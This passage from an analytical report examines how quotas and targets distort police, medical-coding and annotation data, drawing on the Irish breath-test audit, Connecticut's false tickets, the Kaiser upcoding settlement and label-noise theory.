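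Cauley has some evidence that unproductive stops varied more over the month in poorer areas. In precincts where more households received SSI, a disability and old-age benefit, stops that led to neither an arrest nor a summons were about 4.5 per cent less common late in the month, compared with about 2.5 per cent where relatively few households received it. Officers may have lost interest in patrolling poorer areas once they had met their quotas. The gap is small, and there was no clear difference of this kind for arrests or summonses.

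The *Floyd* ruling found that New York's stops were often unjustified and racially discriminatory, but it did not find that the goals alone caused this. If most weak stops are of Black people, racial gaps should narrow when officers make fewer stops. *The George Floyd Effect* found that the Black-white gap narrowed in all but one of the places studied, while the Latino-white gap hardly changed. Abrams and colleagues found mixed evidence on racial disparities over much the same period.

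Differences between cities also make the effect of a quota hard to isolate. In *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) compared more than eight million stops in 16 American cities and found that stop rates varied almost a hundredfold, far more than crime or police funding did. A high stop rate alone is therefore not a sign of a quota.

A direct test would compare the people an officer stops before reaching a target with those the same officer stops afterward. Researchers would need to know which officer made each stop and how many stops that officer had already made. Of the four highway patrols with new quota bans, only Michigan's released any officer identifiers, and Edwards and Rushin found them too inconsistent to use.

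## When do targets lead to invented police records?

An officer short of a target can also report a stop or a test that never happened. An invented record looks like any other, so someone with only the police data can't easily spot it. Auditors in Ireland and Connecticut compared police records with independent counts of the same events, and both found many thousands of records that the counts did not support. Such a mismatch proves that the police total is wrong, but to call it fabrication, an auditor also has to show that the officer knew the record was false, which is much harder.

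### Two counts of Irish breath tests

Since 2006, Irish police have been able to set up checkpoints and breath-test drivers at random. Afterwards, an officer phones a call centre, where a civilian enters the number of tests into the police computer system, PULSE. The hand-held testing device keeps its own count of the tests.

The internal police report *M.A.T./M.I.T. Checkpoint Examination* (O'Sullivan, 2017) compared the two counts from June 2009, when PULSE first had a category for these checkpoints, to April 2017. PULSE showed 3,498,400 tests and the devices had counted 2,040,179, so the police total was too high by 1,458,221, or 71 per cent.

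The device count is partly an estimate. Readings were normally recorded only when a device was calibrated, about every six months, so O'Sullivan's team asked every station for a reading in April 2017. Stations supplied one for 950 of the 1,586 devices, and another 346 were missing. For devices without a current reading, the team used the last one from calibration, which leaves out any later tests. This makes the device count somewhat too low and the excess somewhat too high.

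Mouthpieces provided a second check, because each driver should get a new one. Police had used about 3.29 million since 2006, slightly more than the 3.23 million tests recorded on the devices over those years, but fewer than the 3.5 million recorded on PULSE from 2009 onwards. There were two allegations that officers had blown into a device repeatedly through one mouthpiece to raise its counter. If many officers had done this, the devices should have recorded more tests than the number of mouthpieces used.

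The consultants Crowe Horwath then reviewed the audit for the Policing Authority, the police oversight body. In *Review of Matters Related to Mandatory Intoxicant Testing* (2017), they judged the method robust but thought the true excess was larger, because officers also use the devices at crashes and ordinary traffic stops. Those tests raise the device count but don't appear in PULSE's checkpoint total. The reviewers assumed that traffic units used each of their 410 devices for such tests about twice a week, and that other units used each of their 752 devices for them once a month. That comes to about 404,700 tests over 94 months.

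If the estimate is right, the devices counted only about 1.64 million tests at checkpoints, and PULSE held more than twice as many. O'Sullivan had searched PULSE for tests done elsewhere and concluded that there were relatively few, but officers often don't record such tests. The reviewers' figure is also rough, since it depends on officers' memories of how often they used the devices.

Both counts must cover the same dates. In 2015, a police working group found an excess of only 17 per cent in the south of the country. O'Sullivan dismissed that result because the group's two data sets covered periods that could not be compared, and found an excess of 46 per cent in the same region.

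### Checkpoints with too little time

A device's counter doesn't show where or when each test took place, so O'Sullivan's team looked for false records on PULSE by finding checkpoints where officers could not have done all the tests they reported. An experienced traffic sergeant found that stopping a driver, checking documents and doing the test took five minutes on average, but the team allowed four. At four minutes per test, two officers at a 30-minute checkpoint could test 15 drivers. If PULSE showed 40, the team would count the other 25 as inflated.

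In a random sample of 2,136 checkpoints, 150 broke the rule, with an average of seven tests too many. The team also examined all 3,971 checkpoints with at least 50 reported tests, and half broke the rule. Together the two searches flagged 2,131 checkpoints with 69,644 excess tests, less than 5 per cent of the national discrepancy.

The team estimated from the random sample that 3 to 9 per cent of all checkpoints since July 2010 had inflated figures. The inflation amounted to between 106,177 and 318,530 tests, or 7 to 22 per cent of the national excess. Honest errors can also break the four-minute rule, so this range does not show what proportion officers made up.

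The rule is probably too strict for the largest checkpoints. At some of these, the Policing Authority's reviewers saw officers test drivers in batches, with each test taking only seconds and supervisors discouraging idle conversation. They mention one checkpoint where officers tested more than 1,000 drivers in four hours. At four minutes a driver, that would take at least 17 officers working without a break.

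The rule is too lenient for small checkpoints. An average checkpoint on PULSE lasted 28 minutes and had seven tests, while two officers could have done 14 in that time. An officer could therefore invent a whole checkpoint with an ordinary number of tests, and it would pass.

### Guesses and misunderstandings

Recording errors explain some of the excess. The box for breath tests on PULSE already contained a zero, so a call-taker who typed 5 without deleting the zero recorded 50. O'Sullivan found 61 checkpoints where this had happened, which added 3,528 tests.

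A badly worded question may have done more damage. Call-takers asked officers how many vehicles they had "stopped and controlled". From 2012, the call-takers' manual defined this as the number of drivers tested, but some officers took it to include any car they had stopped, such as one with no tax disc on display. Officers received the definition only in 2016, and in one version of the document it appeared on page 829 of 913. In one recorded call, an officer reported 149 vehicles stopped and controlled, and the call-taker entered 149 breath tests without asking about tests.

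Officers also guessed the number of tests. O'Sullivan's team listened to 89 calls, chosen to illustrate problems it had already noticed, and heard officers openly estimating in about a quarter of them. One said "80, 90 we will say". The Policing Authority's reviewers compared 191 other calls with PULSE and found that call-takers had entered what the officer said in all but three, so typing errors seem to be a minor cause.

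An honest guess can be badly wrong. One officer told the reviewers about pocketing every used mouthpiece at a checkpoint as an experiment. The officer guessed afterwards that there had been about 20 tests, then counted 13 mouthpieces. If everyone overestimated by that much, PULSE would show 54 per cent more tests than the devices did, without anyone lying. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why a large excess is not in itself evidence of dishonesty.

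The direction of the errors is more suspicious. PULSE showed more tests than the devices did in all 28 police divisions, whereas carelessness alone should have produced some errors in each direction. In a separate commentary, the Policing Authority (2017) noted that poor training "never seemed to cause underestimation". However, the confusing question would also have pushed the numbers up, as would a tendency among officers to remember doing more work than they did.

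The excess ranged from 9 per cent in Kerry to 385 per cent in Tipperary. O’Sullivan argued that misunderstandings should have affected the whole country about equally, so the differences pointed to local causes. That is reasonable, but neither O’Sullivan nor the outside reviewers could find a local practice that explained the differences. Officers also moved devices between divisions, which makes the local figures less reliable than the national one.

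### Pressure to report checkpoints

The best evidence of fabrication in Ireland comes from police officers. The reviewers met more than 400 of them and promised that nothing they said would be used in disciplinary proceedings. Officers at a busy urban station said that if managers had authorised three checkpoints for a shift and officers had time for only one, they might record the other two anyway, with false figures. Others said that supervisors had sometimes suggested inflating the numbers.

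Some officers made up tests even for real checkpoints. On an empty road at night, there might be no cars to stop, and some call-takers refused to log a checkpoint with no tests. The officers then made up numbers so that their managers would know they had been there.

In these accounts, the quota was for checkpoints, and the false breath tests were a by-product. The yearly totals fit this, as reported checkpoints rose by 34 per cent between 2010 and 2016 while reported tests fell by 40 per cent. The number of rank-and-file officers fell by 12 per cent over roughly the same period. O'Sullivan concluded that managers had scheduled too many checkpoints without reviewing whether they had the staff, and that this was one reason some officers inflated their figures.

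Many senior officers said they had not pressured anyone. The law required them to authorise each checkpoint in advance for a particular time and place, so they authorised more than they expected officers to carry out. One said, "I schedule 10 checkpoints in the hope that 3 might get done". An officer who saw only the schedule may not have known that three would be enough. Some divisions had also published targets for both checkpoints and breath tests, and a national plan from 2016 proposed 10 per cent more checkpoints each year for five years.

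O'Sullivan found no promotions or other obvious rewards for inflating the figures, and objected that individuals had nothing to gain. The outside reviewers agreed that personal gain was unlikely, since officers earned no overtime for routine checkpoints and the figures were not used in promotion interviews. But people can also lie to avoid trouble. The association for sergeants and inspectors told O'Sullivan that members felt pressed to inflate numbers and feared losing temporary posts if they missed targets. It also said that managers asked units why they had missed a target but never how they had met one. Schweitzer and colleagues also found that a goal with no cash reward led to more false claims among the students they tested.

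The reviewers concluded that some officers had deliberately falsified checkpoint data because of this pressure. The officers had little reason to invent misconduct by their colleagues, so their accounts are good evidence that it happened, but not of how often. O'Sullivan referred the 2,131 flagged checkpoints for further examination and found nothing that merited a criminal investigation. O'Sullivan estimated that checking the recorded call for every checkpoint would take 21 years.

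Invented tests probably make drink-driving look rarer than it is, and a user of the data can work this out without knowing who lied. An officer who invents a test will almost certainly record it as negative, because a positive one leads to an arrest. If 2 per cent of tested drivers really failed, and the records contained 71 per cent more tests than were carried out, with all the extra ones negative, the apparent failure rate would be about 1.2 per cent.

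### Tickets that never reached court

Connecticut's state police send data on the race of the drivers they stop to a state project that looks for racial profiling. In 2022, Hearst Connecticut Media reported that four troopers at one barracks had created hundreds of false tickets to make themselves look more productive. According to The Independent, the force suspended one trooper for ten days and another for two days, and the other two retired before the internal investigation ended.

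The profiling project then audited the rest of the force by comparing troopers' records with state court records. The courts handle every traffic ticket, so a genuine ticket should appear in both. CT Mirror reports that the auditors reviewed more than 800,000 infractions submitted by 1,301 troopers between 2014 and 2021. In June 2023, they reported at least 25,966 false or inaccurate records and said the total might exceed 58,000. That is roughly 3 to 7 per cent of the records, a far smaller proportion than in Ireland.

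The ACLU of Connecticut (2023), a civil liberties group, noted that the doubtful records came from at least 311 troopers and 76 constables. Linking records to people is an advantage over the Irish audit, because an investigator can ask a trooper about a particular ticket. But court files cover only tickets, so checking police records against them can't detect an invented stop recorded as a warning.

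The unsupported records overrepresented white drivers. The state police also failed to report at least 2.5 per cent of genuine tickets, which disproportionately involved people of colour. Both errors make the share of tickets given to minority drivers look smaller than it is. For example, if 250 of every 1,000 genuine tickets go to Black or Hispanic drivers, adding 33 false tickets for white drivers and leaving out 25 genuine ones for Black or Hispanic drivers would lower the minority share from 25 per cent to about 22 per cent.

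This example uses the audit's minimum figures but the most extreme assumption about race, so the statewide effect may have been smaller. The effect could have been larger in places with many false records, such as the barracks where the four troopers worked. We can't tell from the racial skew whether the false records were deliberate, because troopers might have chosen "white" to avoid attention when inventing a driver or out of habit when filling in forms carelessly.

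### The search for intent in Connecticut

Governor Ned Lamont urged people not to jump to conclusions and said that much of the misreporting might have been inadvertent. He ordered an independent investigation, led by the former federal prosecutor Deirdre Daly, and announced its results in *Governor Lamont Receives Final Report of Independent Investigation* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2024). Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Daly's team attributed the problem mainly to poor data entry and training rather than intentional falsification. The team also criticised the state police for "serious failures" that let bad practices continue, and said a better response to the misconduct discovered in 2018 could have improved the data.

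Careless entry can produce a ticket without a court record, for instance if a trooper submits the same stop twice or marks a warning as a ticket. Newsday reports that Daly's team found no proof of misconduct behind some of the over-reporting but could not determine the cause either. The newspaper also reports that police leaders planned to refer another five to eight troopers to internal affairs.

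State police investigators eventually looked at 16 sworn officers, 13 of them troopers, according to *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data*, a statement from DESPP, the department that runs the force. Those 16 are a small fraction of the 387 troopers and constables with doubtful records, but the others did not necessarily make honest mistakes. The ACLU of Connecticut said in *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024) that Daly's report had only reinforced its concerns.

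The evidence about quotas is weaker still. The published accounts of the four troopers' case do not mention a number they had to reach, and formal ticket quotas were illegal in Connecticut. Their alleged motive was to look productive, which could come from an informal expectation or from personal ambition.

### Better evidence of a quota's effect

Irish police data could be used to test whether targets cause false records, because only some divisions' plans set targets for breath tests. If the excess of recorded tests over actual tests was consistently larger in those divisions, or grew after they adopted a target, the case against targets would be much stronger.

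Police forces elsewhere have had similar trouble. O'Sullivan describes a 2007 investigation in Queensland, Australia, which found that officers had falsified some breath tests but did not establish how many. In another force, which O'Sullivan does not name, the number of tests dropped noticeably when officers switched to a device that made them more accountable. The officers may have stopped inventing tests or done fewer real ones.

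Northern Ireland's police use a device that automatically records the date, time and result of each breath test, and stops working if nobody downloads its data for 35 days. Officers do not report the number of tests themselves, so they do not have to guess or interpret confusing questions. They could still add false tests by blowing into the device, but these would be hard to explain as miscounting.

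## How do quotas change the diagnoses in medical records?

A diagnosis in a medical record depends on judgement at more than one stage. A doctor decides what is wrong with the patient and how much to write down, and then a coder turns the notes into codes. A daily chart quota gives coders a reason to leave diagnoses out or record them vaguely, while doctors whose employer wants more diagnoses per patient have a reason to add them.

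### From a patient's chart to a list of codes

In Alberta, a patient's chart goes to the hospital's records department after discharge. According to Lucyk and colleagues, a coder there reads the discharge summary, progress notes, surgical reports and other documents, and assigns codes from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The coder marks one diagnosis as the one most responsible for the stay. Another condition normally counts as significant only if a doctor documented it and it either needed more than maintenance treatment, lengthened the stay by at least a day, or significantly affected the patient's care. Coders can choose whether to add less important diagnoses.

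Coders may not make their own diagnoses. If a doctor records a test result that shows how advanced a patient's kidney disease is, but doesn't name the stage, the coder must enter "chronic kidney disease, unspecified". A vague code can therefore be correct no matter how much time the coder has.

Who codes diagnoses varies by country. Canadian coders train for the job and pass a national exam, while hospitals in England use office staff without clinical training. In Portugal the coders are doctors, most of whom code part-time. American doctors also enter diagnoses when they see patients.

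In the United States, diagnosis codes help determine what hospitals and insurers earn. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, pays hospitals a set amount for each type of stay. As Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues explain in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (2024), many types have two or three levels of severity, and a single code for a major complication can move a patient to the top level. Each level has a payment weight, which is multiplied by the hospital's base rate. If the base rate were $6,000, a code that raised the weight from 1.0 to 1.5 would add $3,000 to the payment.

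Private insurers can also run Medicare plans, through a program called Medicare Advantage. The government pays them a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted for the member's diagnoses so that plans with sicker members receive more. To count toward the payment, a diagnosis must come from a face-to-face visit. For outpatients, the condition must also have required or affected care at that visit, so a condition that the patient really has may not qualify.

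### The pressure of charts per day

The Alberta coders whom Lucyk and colleagues interviewed had quotas of up to 30 charts a day for hospital stays, or up to 180 for outpatient and emergency visits. At 180 charts, a day of seven and a half hours allows two and a half minutes for each. All 28 said they could meet their quotas. Managers said they cared most about quality, but one coder felt that "the most important thing now is quantity and not quality". Casual coders, who move between hospitals towards the end of the month to help them finish, felt especially pressured. One said people in a regular post had more time to look for an answer and study it.

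Many charts are also incomplete. The records department has a monthly deadline but doctors don't, and some take up to a year to write a discharge summary. One coder estimated that as many as 80 per cent of charts arrived without one. Coders then have to work from the other notes, which may give only the diagnosis at admission. They are supposed to go back to the record when the summary arrives, but Lucyk and colleagues concluded that they have too much work to do this.

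Coders in a hurry may also settle for an unspecified code instead of searching the chart for more detail. Asking the doctor would often be the best solution, but city hospitals strongly discouraged this. Lucyk and colleagues traced most of the problems to doctors' notes, though they had expected to find most of them in the coding itself. A quota probably makes poor notes more harmful, because coders have less time to make up for them.

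Some charts take far longer to code than others. *Data Analytics of Codified Patient Data* (Alakrawi, 2017) analysed how long coders in American hospitals spent on 323,112 charts. Charts for patients with heart and circulatory conditions took 44 minutes on average. The slowest group, which included patients who had spent more than four days on a ventilator, averaged 155 minutes. Each extra day in hospital added about 1.4 minutes, after allowing for other differences. Both averages are much longer than the 18 minutes that Alberta's quota allows, but American and Canadian coding rules differ, so the gap doesn't prove that Alberta's coders rush.

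### What happened when nurses re-read the charts

An earlier study in the same province found no sign that busier coders did worse work. *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* (Hennessy, Quan and colleagues, 2010) examined 422,618 records that 59 coders produced at four Calgary hospitals between 2002 and 2007. The twelve high-volume coders, who had each completed at least 13,000 records, entered an average of 4.2 diagnoses per record, compared with 4.3 for the others. Both groups used about one unspecified code per record.

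The researchers also had a reference record. Two nurses with coding experience had re-read a random sample of charts and marked 32 conditions as present or absent. For 1,292 of these charts, the researchers could compare the nurses' findings with the original codes. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of charts on which the two readings agree, and pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. Suppose the coders and the nurses each record a condition in 10 per cent of charts. They would agree on 82 per cent of charts by chance, mostly because both would usually mark the condition as absent. If they actually agreed on 95 per cent, kappa would be 0.13 / 0.18, or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

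Kappa was similar for high-volume and other coders on most of the 32 conditions, and neither group did consistently better on the rest. Hennessy and colleagues concluded that a coder's volume of work did not affect the validity of the data. They attributed this to the hospitals' training and shared management.

Another result is less reassuring. Between the first and last years of the study, the number of records coded annually rose by 48 per cent, from 69,613 to 102,842, while the average number of diagnoses per record fell from 5.2 to 3.9. One would expect this if coders had less time for each chart. The share of diagnoses with an unspecified code hardly changed (25 per cent in the first year, 23 per cent in the last), so if coders were hurried, they seem to have left diagnoses out rather than made them vaguer.

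Hennessy and colleagues considered other explanations. Coding managers said that coders had probably stopped recording some optional diagnoses, doctors' notes may have become less detailed, and patients may have been less ill. The researchers also expected time pressure to have a visible effect at busy times of year, but found no difference between seasons. However, they compared three-month periods, and a rush at the end of every month would affect all four about equally.

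### Two more studies of coders' work

In Alakrawi's dissertation, longer coding times went with more accurate codes, with a correlation of 0.316. But the times and accuracy scores came from different charts. Alakrawi matched accuracy scores for 1,010 audited cases with a larger set of coding times by payment group, so nobody knows how long the audited charts took. At most, the correlation suggests that the kinds of case that usually take longer had more accurate codes. It can't show that a coder who slowed down would make fewer mistakes.

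Alakrawi acknowledges that the matching broke an assumption behind the correlation. The auditors also knew they were reviewing someone else's codes, which may have affected their judgement. They found about 94 per cent of the codes accurate.

Portuguese coders also blame doctors' notes more than their own workload. In *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, Santos, Pimenta and colleagues (2026) report a 2022 survey answered by 162 coders, about 11 per cent of those invited. Two-thirds said doctors frequently copied and pasted text in patients' records, and 98 per cent agreed that incomplete records harmed coding. Half thought a fall in the number of coders had contributed to delays. Still, 78 per cent considered the data good enough for funding hospitals, and 75 per cent considered it good enough for clinical research.

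The survey did not measure the effect of daily quotas. Portuguese hospitals have a monthly deadline, the seventh day of the following month, but about a third of respondents reported delays of two months or more. A deadline that hospitals often miss may put less pressure on coders than a daily count that a manager checks.

Santos and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep the number of admissions coded per day within 5 per cent of the national median for similar hospitals. They propose the same margin for the number of secondary diagnoses recorded in each payment group. They intend these targets as quality checks, alongside an audit accuracy above 95 per cent, but managers could turn them into quotas. A hospital below both medians would then have to code faster and find more diagnoses.

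### Why coders and re-read charts may disagree

The Calgary comparison can't detect harm that affects all coders equally. If fast and slow coders all worked from charts without discharge summaries and had no time to return to those charts later, they would miss the same diagnoses and agree equally poorly with the nurses.

The "high-volume" coders also weren't necessarily fast. Someone who worked 230 days a year for all five years would have reached the threshold of 13,000 records by coding about 11 a day. The most productive coder, with 24,631 records, would have averaged about 21 a day on the same schedule. A coder who worked very quickly for one year and then left would have counted as low-volume.

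The nurses checked only whether each condition was present, so a vague code could sometimes count as correct. Coders in the interviews worried about losing detail, such as the type of pancreatitis. They may be right that quotas make them leave out this detail, while the Calgary records were still reliable about whether a patient had cancer or heart failure.

The interviews have weaknesses too. Lucyk and colleagues asked about barriers to good coding, which invites people to describe the worst conditions they've worked in, and they didn't check the codes. They also did the interviews about ten years after the Calgary records began to shrink, and quotas and working conditions may have changed by then.

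The two studies are compatible if coders prioritize the main diagnoses and drop optional ones when time is short, much as radiologists may stop searching after a first finding. Hospitals could test this by logging the time spent on each chart, then re-reading charts from the middle and the end of the same month. Until someone does, the evidence that chart quotas harm diagnosis data is mainly coders' own accounts and the fall in diagnoses per record in Calgary.

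### Targets for added diagnoses

The best-documented case of pressure in the other direction is that of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health group that runs insurance plans and has its own groups of doctors. In January 2026, five of its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had sent Medicare invalid diagnosis codes. According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the group pressed doctors in California and Colorado to add diagnoses to the records of past visits between 2009 and 2018. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it was liable.

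The Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022) alleges that Kaiser's software searched patients' records for diagnoses from previous years that doctors had not repeated in the current year, and picked out only those that would increase Kaiser's payments. Doctors in Northern California had a goal of "refreshing" 99 per cent of these diagnoses, and by 2012 the region had reached 99.2 per cent. One facility offered a bonus to doctors who addressed more than 90 per cent of the software's suggestions, with larger rewards for reaching 98 per cent.

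Suppose a doctor's list contains 200 old diagnoses, and 20 of them no longer apply. A doctor who confirms only the 180 true ones reaches 90 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent means confirming 198, including 18 that are false, unless the doctor can get the false ones taken off the list. The complaint describes a procedure for removing diagnoses in Northern California, but doctors had to justify each refusal in writing, and colleagues who had never seen the patient reviewed the refusal. Adding a diagnosis generally needed no further review.

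A coding director in Colorado said she could add diagnoses at "two a minute". At that speed, accepting all 20 false diagnoses would take ten minutes. If each refusal took five minutes to write, rejecting them would take an hour and forty minutes. The time saved could give a doctor a reason to accept a doubtful diagnosis even without a bonus.

The government alleged that between 2009 and 2018, doctors added about half a million diagnoses after visits, which brought in around $1 billion. More than 30 per cent of the additions came over 90 days after the visit, and more than 6,000 came over a year later. Doctors added nearly three times as many diagnoses in December as in January, a year-end rush that some employees called the "dash for cash". Additions made more than 90 days after the visit were about eleven times as numerous in December as in January.

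Some of this increase would happen without a target, because by December there is almost a full year of visits to correct. But a doctor who forgot to write something down would probably notice fairly soon. Two of Kaiser's compliance managers testified that additions made more than 60 days after a visit were rarely or never appropriate.

### Two diagnoses that spread

Some goals covered specific diseases. The complaint alleges that Kaiser told its facilities in Northern California what percentage of patients should have a diagnosis of aortic atherosclerosis, a hardening of the body's largest artery. Radiologists were told to mention any calcium in the artery, software searched their reports for the term, and other doctors were then asked to add the diagnosis. From 2012, 40 per cent of a facility's performance money depended on how well it coded this condition and three others.

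Doctors in the region added the diagnosis to past visits 67 times in 2010 and about 10,500 times in 2012. The share of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage patients in California with the diagnosis rose from about 2 per cent, roughly the same as in traditional Medicare, to over 40 per cent by 2018.

Many of those patients probably did have hardened arteries. One Kaiser doctor objected that the condition was "nearly ubiquitous" at their age and almost never mattered clinically. If so, 40 per cent may be closer to the true rate than 2 per cent was. But the diagnosis no longer meant the same thing. Before the campaign, it probably identified patients whose arteries had concerned a doctor, and afterwards it included many whose scans happened to show calcium. Someone using the records to study how the disease progresses would find that it had apparently become more common and much milder.

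Diagnoses of cachexia, a severe wasting of the body, are a clearer case of error. In 2011, doctors in Northern California began receiving requests to add this diagnosis for patients software had flagged. Some protested that the patients were naturally thin. An internal review found that in over 90 per cent of cases where doctors added cachexia after a request, the supporting notes were missing or contradicted the diagnosis.

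Doctors in Northern California added cachexia to records of past visits more than 120 times as often as those in Southern California and Colorado, where Kaiser had no such campaign. This is some of the best evidence in the complaint that the campaign changed the records, because differences between patients could hardly explain a gap that large. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a quota, since the software, the requests and the performance goals worked together.

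Software can also keep an old mistake in the record. One doctor complained about having to reject the same incorrect kidney diagnosis for perhaps the third year in a row. A less persistent doctor might have accepted it, and the software could then have found it again the next year. A researcher who saw the diagnosis recorded three years in a row might take the repetition as confirmation.

### What Kaiser and its auditors said

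Kaiser Permanente (2022) disputed the allegations, saying that its policies were good-faith readings of sometimes vague and incomplete guidance and that it had performed well in Medicare's own audits for nearly a decade. In a statement to MedCity News (2026), it described the case as a disagreement over Medicare's documentation requirements, not the quality of care. It said it had settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of a trial, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Kaiser affiliates will pay $556M to settle a lawsuit alleging Medicare fraud*.

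In 2015, the Northern California doctors' group audited more than 27,000 records with added diagnoses and found that about 75 per cent broke the rules. For aortic atherosclerosis, the figure was nearly 80 per cent. But the auditors counted a diagnosis as an error if, for example, the doctor had added it more than a month late or the visit had nothing to do with it. A patient could have the disease and still be counted, so anyone reusing the data can't treat the 75 per cent as the share of false diagnoses.

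Some of the diagnoses appear to have been false. The complaint describes a doctor who added a breathing disorder found only in obese people to the record of a woman who was 5 foot 9 and weighed 108 pounds. Other patients were diagnosed with malnutrition although their notes described them as obese. A second audit, in 2016, found hundreds of added diagnoses that the visit notes contradicted. Kaiser's defence is more convincing for hardened arteries than for cases like these. But the government chose its examples to win a lawsuit, and they don't show how common such errors were.

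### Upcoding across American hospitals

Crespin and colleagues tried to measure upcoding on a larger scale, using nearly 38 million hospital stays in five states. Between 2011 and 2019, the rate of patients discharged at the highest severity level rose by 41 per cent, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people. The average stay remained at 4.9 days, although sicker patients would normally stay longer.

To estimate how much of the rise came from changes in coding, the researchers built a statistical model from the earliest year. It predicted the chance that a stay would receive the highest severity level from the patient's age, sex, race, insurance, earlier health and length of stay, and from the hospital. They then applied the model to later patients, as if hospitals had gone on coding in the old way. (Hospitals moved to a new version of the codes partway through, so the researchers had to build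 a second model and assume that upcoding did not change between 2015 and 2016.)

The predicted figure for 2019 was 19.4 per 1,000, an increase of only 13 per cent. The gap between that and the actual figure of 24.2 accounts for about two-thirds of the total rise, and Crespin and colleagues associated it with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019. Some codes spread quickly. Among patients in hospital for heart failure, the share with a code for one acute form of it rose from 2.7 per cent in 2016 to 20.6 per cent in 2019.

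The researchers define upcoding more broadly than this report does, to include accurate codes that hospitals had previously failed to record. They call their estimate an upper bound, because patients may also have become sicker in ways the model didn't measure. But the model's measure of earlier health depends on recorded conditions, so if hospitals recorded those more fully too, the model would count some of the upcoding as worse health.

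Crespin and colleagues studied a payment system, not quotas. A hospital can earn more from severe diagnoses without giving any doctor or coder a target, for example by hiring specialists to review charts. Their estimate shows how much a hospital might hope to gain from setting a target, but not how many hospitals set one.

Changes in what Medicare pays for can also change what doctors record. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* describes a Senate report on dementia diagnoses. Medicare removed dementia from its list of paid diagnoses in 2014, partly because of concerns about upcoding. After Medicare restored it in 2020, the rate of new dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage rose by 11.5 per cent relative to traditional Medicare. Insurers may have exaggerated or looked harder for a disease that doctors often miss.

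### Omissions and additions in the same dataset

Developers who train models on diagnosis codes may combine records from many hospitals, and missing and false diagnoses can then cancel out in the totals. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have diabetes. Rushed coders at the first omit 40 of these cases, and doctors with a diagnosis goal at the second add 40 false ones. The combined data show 400 cases among 2,000 patients, which is the correct number, but the records of 80 patients are wrong. The second hospital also appears to have 50% more diabetic patients than the first.

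Re-reading the charts would probably uncover the omissions, as long as the doctors had mentioned diabetes somewhere in their notes. It might not uncover the additions, because once a doctor has added a diagnosis to the notes of an old visit, a nurse who re-reads the chart will find apparent support for the code. To detect these, an auditor would need to see when the doctor made each addition and compare it with the original note.

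## What do these distortions do to a trained model?

Missing and false diagnoses that cancel out in a total still distort what a model learns, because it learns which kinds of patient tend to have each code. Random errors mostly reduce how much a model can learn from a given number of records. Systematic errors, poor coverage and fabrication can teach it something false, and collecting more records in the same way doesn't fix that.

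### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian, and each label is wrong with probability r, whatever the image shows. A model that is wrong about a share R of the images can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the model is wrong and the label right, which has probability R(1 − r), or the model is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − R)r. (If both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two answers.) The total rate of disagreement is

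r + R(1 − 2r)

If r, the rate at which labels are randomly flipped, is 14 per cent, a model that is wrong on 5 per cent of images disagrees with 17.6 per cent of the labels, and one that is wrong on 10 per cent disagrees with 21.2 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.6, a factor of 1 − 2r = 0.72. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this result to Angluin and Laird, who introduced this model of noise in 1988. On average, random flips don't change the models' ranking as long as r is below one half.

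A smaller gap takes more labels to detect. The chance variation in a measured error rate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap 0.72 times as large takes 1/0.72², or about 1.9 times, as many labels to see equally clearly. Diochnos proves that the following number of labels, m, is enough to choose a good model from a list of H candidates, one of which is perfect:

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2r)²)

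With this many labels, the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of them has a true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of labels needed depends on their error rate r only through (1 − 2r)², so n noisy labels are about as useful as n(1 − 2r)² clean ones.

This rule gives a value for each of the sets that the worker in the earlier example could produce in eight hours.

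| How the worker labels | Labels | Wrong | Rough worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All carefully | 480 | 5% | 389 |
| Quota of 800, some in a hurry | 800 | 14% | 415 |
| All in a hurry | 1,440 | 20% | 518 |
| Quota of 800, some blind clicks | 800 | 24% | 220 |

If the errors are random, the quota of 800 does no harm here, and a higher one would help. The quota of 800 does serious harm only if the worker meets it by clicking without looking.

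The squared factor may be too pessimistic. A lower bound in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) shows that some loss is unavoidable whatever the training method, but it multiplies the value of the labels by 1 − 2r, without the square. The quota set would then still be worth more than the careful set, at 576 clean labels against 432.

But some training methods handle noise much worse than the formula suggests. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a proof by Long and Servedio that randomly flipping labels can reduce a family of simple classifiers to little better than guessing.

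### New images or second opinions

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for more images or for more labels on each image. By the squared rule, three hurried labels on three different images are worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 clean labels. If all three are on the same image, their majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time and is worth only 0.63 of a clean label. Labelling new images is therefore the better use of the budget if the images themselves are free.

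*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reached the same conclusion for workers above a certain quality, and supported it with experiments on real and simulated crowd labels. But in the experiments in *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022), relabelling old examples became more valuable as noise increased, because the classifiers did badly once too many labels were wrong. The squared rule probably overstates the usefulness of very noisy data when developers use ordinary training methods.

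### A hundred random labels for every correct one

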